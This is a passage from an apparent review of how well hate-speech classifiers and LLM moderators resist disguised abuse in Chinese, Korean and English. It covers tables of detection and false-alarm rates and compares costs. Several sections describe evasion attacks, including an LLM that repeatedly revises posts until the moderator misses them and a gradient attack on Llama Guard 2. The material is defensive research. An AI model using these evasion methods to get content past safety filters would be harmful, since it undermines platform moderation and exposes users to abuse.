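An average false positive rate can hide much higher rates for particular groups of users. Classifiers flag harmless posts that name a group, and they also tend to flag slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed.

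The effect on false alarms for posts that name a group depends on which harmless examples the training data includes. In Sen and colleagues' hate speech test, training with contrast edits raised false alarms on tweets that name a group. The German project greatly reduced such errors with training data that included thousands of harmless newspaper sentences, but this result comes from a test suite, so the gain on real posts could be smaller.

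Mou and Lee tried to make their classifier treat groups equally by changing the loss function. During training, they replace a group's name in a text with another, for example changing "lesbian" to "homosexual", and add a penalty equal to the difference between the classifier's scores for the two versions. This encourages consistent scores but doesn't prevent false alarms. If "My neighbour is a lesbian" and "My neighbour is homosexual" both score 0.90, the penalty is zero and the classifier wrongly flags both.

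Vidgen and colleagues report no separate error rates for reclaimed slurs or dialect, and none of their 12 tactics for writing harmless text is specifically about either, though the tactics do include replies to hate speech by members of the targeted group. The annotators were mostly British, and none identified solely as Black, so they may have written few harmless examples in African American English. A developer could collect harmless posts from speakers of the dialect and compare the classifier's false alarms on them before and after adversarial training.

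## Do large language models used as moderators still need this training?

A platform can now give a large language model a post and a written policy and ask whether the post breaks the policy. In the published tests, these models recognise a good deal of disguised abuse without special training but still miss much of it. Training on altered posts brought small Korean classifiers close to the performance of a much larger model. There is little evidence on whether the same training would help the largest current models.

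### Three kinds of moderator

A small fine-tuned classifier, such as BERT, has a few hundred million parameters at most. When the moderation policy changes, the classifier usually needs new labels and more training.

A prompted language model has billions of parameters. It reads the policy and the post together and writes its answer as text. A developer changes the policy by editing the prompt.

A safety model is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify text. One example is Llama Guard 2, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked using its gradients.

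Large models might handle misspellings better because their training data contains far more text, including forum posts full of typos and slang. The tokeniser still breaks "usleess" into odd fragments, but similar fragments may have appeared in the training data in sentences that made the meaning clear.

This works less well when a disguise has several possible readings. In Chinese, people sometimes shorten a word to the first letter of each syllable in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in the Latin alphabet. The letters "sr" can stand for *sha ren* (to kill someone) or *sheng ri* (birthday), so a model that flags every "sr" would also flag birthday wishes.

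### First tests on disguised Chinese

Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, tested all three kinds of moderator on 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive. In every sentence, offensive or harmless, they replaced about 30% of the characters with either homophones (characters that sound the same) or emoji.

The table shows macro F1 scores, with the language models instructed in Chinese. COLDetector is a small BERT classifier. The researchers fine-tuned the next three models on ordinary offensive and harmless posts but only prompted GPT-4o.

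| Detector | Original text | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, fine-tuned | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

GPT-4o did better on disguised text than any of the other models did on the original text. But homophones lowered its score by 7 points, compared with 4 for COLDetector, so its advantage came from being a better detector overall, not from being less sensitive to disguises.

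Xiao and colleagues also tried giving the models each sentence in pinyin, since a homophone sounds like the word it replaces. They report that this made every model worse on the homophones, but in their figures GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741. Its score on the original text fell from 0.796 to 0.763.

### Eight disguises and nine models

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, tested nine language models on eight ways of disguising toxic words. They started with 2,533 toxic sentences, used GPT-4o-mini to find the toxic words, and altered only those words. Four native speakers rated the altered sentences for readability, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 3 out of 5.

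With Chinese instructions, the models caught an average of 86% of the original toxic sentences and 71% of the altered ones. Homophones lowered the average most, to 51%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, fell from 92% to 49% on homophones. Replacing simplified characters with traditional ones did not reduce detection, and GPT-4o caught more of these sentences (94%) than of the originals (81%). It may have treated the unusual characters as suspicious. The researchers did not alter any harmless sentences, so their results can't rule this out.

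The wording of the prompt affected detection as much as many of the disguises did. GPT-4o caught 73% of the altered sentences with Chinese instructions but only 44% with English ones. Qwen-turbo caught 86% of the sentences with lookalike characters using the original Chinese prompt, but only 47% using a shortened version.

A change of model version can have a similar effect. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) compared dated versions of OpenAI's GPT models and found that their detection of hate speech varied considerably. For example, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 had a higher threshold for labeling a tweet hateful, so they flagged fewer tweets, which raised precision but lowered recall. A platform that relies on a prompted model therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever the provider updates the model.

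### Fine-tuning on ten altered examples

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to improve GPT-4o-mini. They put ten altered examples with explanations in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 10 to 40 examples, or gave it a prompt that divided the task into steps. The step-by-step prompt told the model to look for possible abuse, restore any disguised words and then judge the restored sentence. The first three numeric columns show the share of toxic sentences caught.

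| Method | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emoji | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 97.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |

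Fine-tuning on just ten examples made the model flag almost a third of harmless sentences. In one of them, the writer admired a person who ran five kilometres a day and joked that their own legs would break. On a platform with 10,000 posts, 100 of them toxic and all disguised by splitting characters, the fine-tuned model would catch 39 more toxic posts than the original but flag about 2,760 more harmless ones.

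Fine-tuning also seems to have made the model more likely to flag text as hateful without teaching it to decipher the disguises. Native speakers who checked its explanations found that it had misinterpreted 43% to 74% of the altered sentences, depending on the disguise. The paper doesn't state how many of the ten training examples were harmless, but if few or none were, that imbalance could explain the false alarms.

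The step-by-step prompt gave nearly the same protection with few extra false alarms. It looks like the best of the three options, but it may help less with new disguises because it names the same ones the researchers tested. A developer can add a new disguise to the prompt in minutes, whereas retraining takes new examples and computing time.

The false alarm rates need independent confirmation because they are inconsistent with the paper's F1 scores. If GPT-4o-mini caught 85.5% of the original toxic sentences and flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones, its F1 on those sentences should be about 0.91, but the published score is 0.60. The paper doesn't specify which sentences the score covers.

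### Thousands of altered Korean pairs

A larger training set with altered harmless text gave much better results in Korean. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the KOTOX dataset, in which every toxic sentence has a neutral version. A program applies perturbation augmentation by altering both in the same way. It changes sounds, swaps in lookalike symbols, mixes in other scripts, rearranges syllables or adds emoji, combining two to four of these types in each pair.

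The researchers started with 2,294 pairs and made three altered versions of each. They used 5,505 altered pairs for training and 690 for testing. The table shows F1 scores for two small classifiers.

| Classifier | Training text | Original test text | Altered test text |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | Original | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| XLM-R | Altered | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| XLM-R | Both | 96.16 | 88.13 |
| RoBERTa | Original | 91.86 | 69.98 |
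| RoBERTa | Altered | 92.02 | 84.97 |
| RoBERTa | Both | 92.68 | 86.94 |

XLM-R is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and its pretraining on many languages did little by itself to protect it against altered text. It scored 41 points lower on altered text than on original text until it was trained on altered pairs. That training did not reduce its score on original text.

The altered neutral sentences probably explain much of the difference from the Chinese fine-tuning experiment. Strange spelling was equally common in both classes, so the classifiers couldn't use it as evidence of toxicity. But KOTOX also had hundreds of times as many training examples, and the models were different, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

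An F1 of 96 on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences means XLM-R wrongly flagged at most about 8% of the neutral ones. That rules out the sort of overcorrection seen in Chinese, but a rate of 8% would still be far too high for a platform where 1% of posts are hateful.

With this training, the small classifiers nearly matched GPT-4.1 prompted with five examples, and in some cases beat it. GPT-4.1 was still much better at working out what an altered sentence said. The researchers asked models to restore altered neutral sentences and measured how many short character sequences matched the original. GPT-4.1 scored 52.6, three fine-tuned open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 34 to 40, and native speakers averaged 82.1. A small classifier can therefore recognise a disguised insult without being able to decode the whole sentence.

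The test used the same alteration rules as the training data, so it doesn't show how the classifiers would handle text disguised in new ways. Lee and colleagues collected 144 disguised reviews from travel and map websites, and fine-tuning helped the larger open models restore those too. They did not use the reviews to test toxicity detection.

### Results with current models

The 2026 tests of the newest models mostly use Chinese. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,002 harmful posts that had got past moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. All used evasive wording, such as homophones, split characters or code words. The table shows the share that each model missed.

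| Model | Posts missed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% |

These posts are harder to catch than ordinary abuse because moderation had already missed them all. On average, the new models caught about 62% of them. But only a fifth were abusive, and the rest were pornography, spam, gambling or advertising, so the catch rate for abuse alone could be quite different. The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a model could score well by flagging too much.

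The average miss rate rose to 80.3% overall and 62.5% for abuse when another language model repeatedly revised the posts based on the moderator's answers. On average, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 missed about two-thirds of the disguised replies that Kang and colleagues generated.

Jian and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller language models on 5,000 posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. This hardly helped against the repeated revisions. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B but rose slightly for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The posts were ordinary moderation examples, not ones chosen because they fooled these models, so the result is little evidence for or against adversarial training.

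Some trained detectors cope well with altered spelling. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested a detector of harmful chat on 500 examples. Replacing half the content words with pinyin lowered its F1 by only 0.0014, and replacing Chinese words with English ones lowered it by 0.0043. The experiment did not isolate what made the detector robust, and harmful chat is a broader category than hate speech.

The newest English results do not test a current large model on altered posts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* had GPT-5-mini label unaltered texts that older language models had written about identity groups. Its F1 was 0.865, only slightly better than the 0.844 of TweetHate, a small fine-tuned classifier. GPT-5-mini also labeled about 18% of the harmless texts as hateful, so using a newer and larger model doesn't necessarily fix false alarms.

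The studies that retrained a moderator on altered text and measured the result used small classifiers or GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune a current model on altered hateful and non-hateful posts, attack it again, and count its false alarms on ordinary posts.

### What developers disclose

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's approach to moderation, which includes careful labelling instructions, data quality checks and several methods for making the model robust. To find rare kinds of content, OpenAI also used active learning, in which a model helps choose which new examples people should label. Like adversarial data collection, this directs human effort to useful examples, but those examples need not come from anyone trying to fool the model.

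Outside tests can show whether a commercial detector has improved, but not why. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found that a September 2024 version of OpenAI's newer moderation model was slightly more robust to attacks than the model it replaced. The improvement could come from training on attacks, a better base model or other changes.

### What would it cost?

The available figures allow only a rough cost comparison between running a large model on every post and retraining a small one. The $15 budget in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* covered labelling 16,524 texts with GPT-5-mini and generating some of them with other OpenAI models, so labelling cost at most $0.91 per thousand texts. At that rate, labelling a million posts a day would cost a platform up to about $900 daily, though a longer policy in the prompt or a larger model would raise the price.

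Retraining a small classifier mainly requires new labelled examples. Jian and colleagues paid annotators about 2.45 yuan per post, so labelling 5,000 posts would cost roughly 12,250 yuan, or $1,750 at seven yuan to the dollar. At its maximum cost in this example, the large model would cost that much in about two days. The labelling estimate excludes computing, running the small classifier and finding the disguised posts. A platform would also have to repeat the process as disguises changed.

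A platform could save money by running a small classifier on every post and sending only the uncertain ones to a large model. But a hateful post disguised well enough to get a very low score from the classifier would never reach the large model. The small classifier would therefore still need training on altered posts, even if the large model did not.
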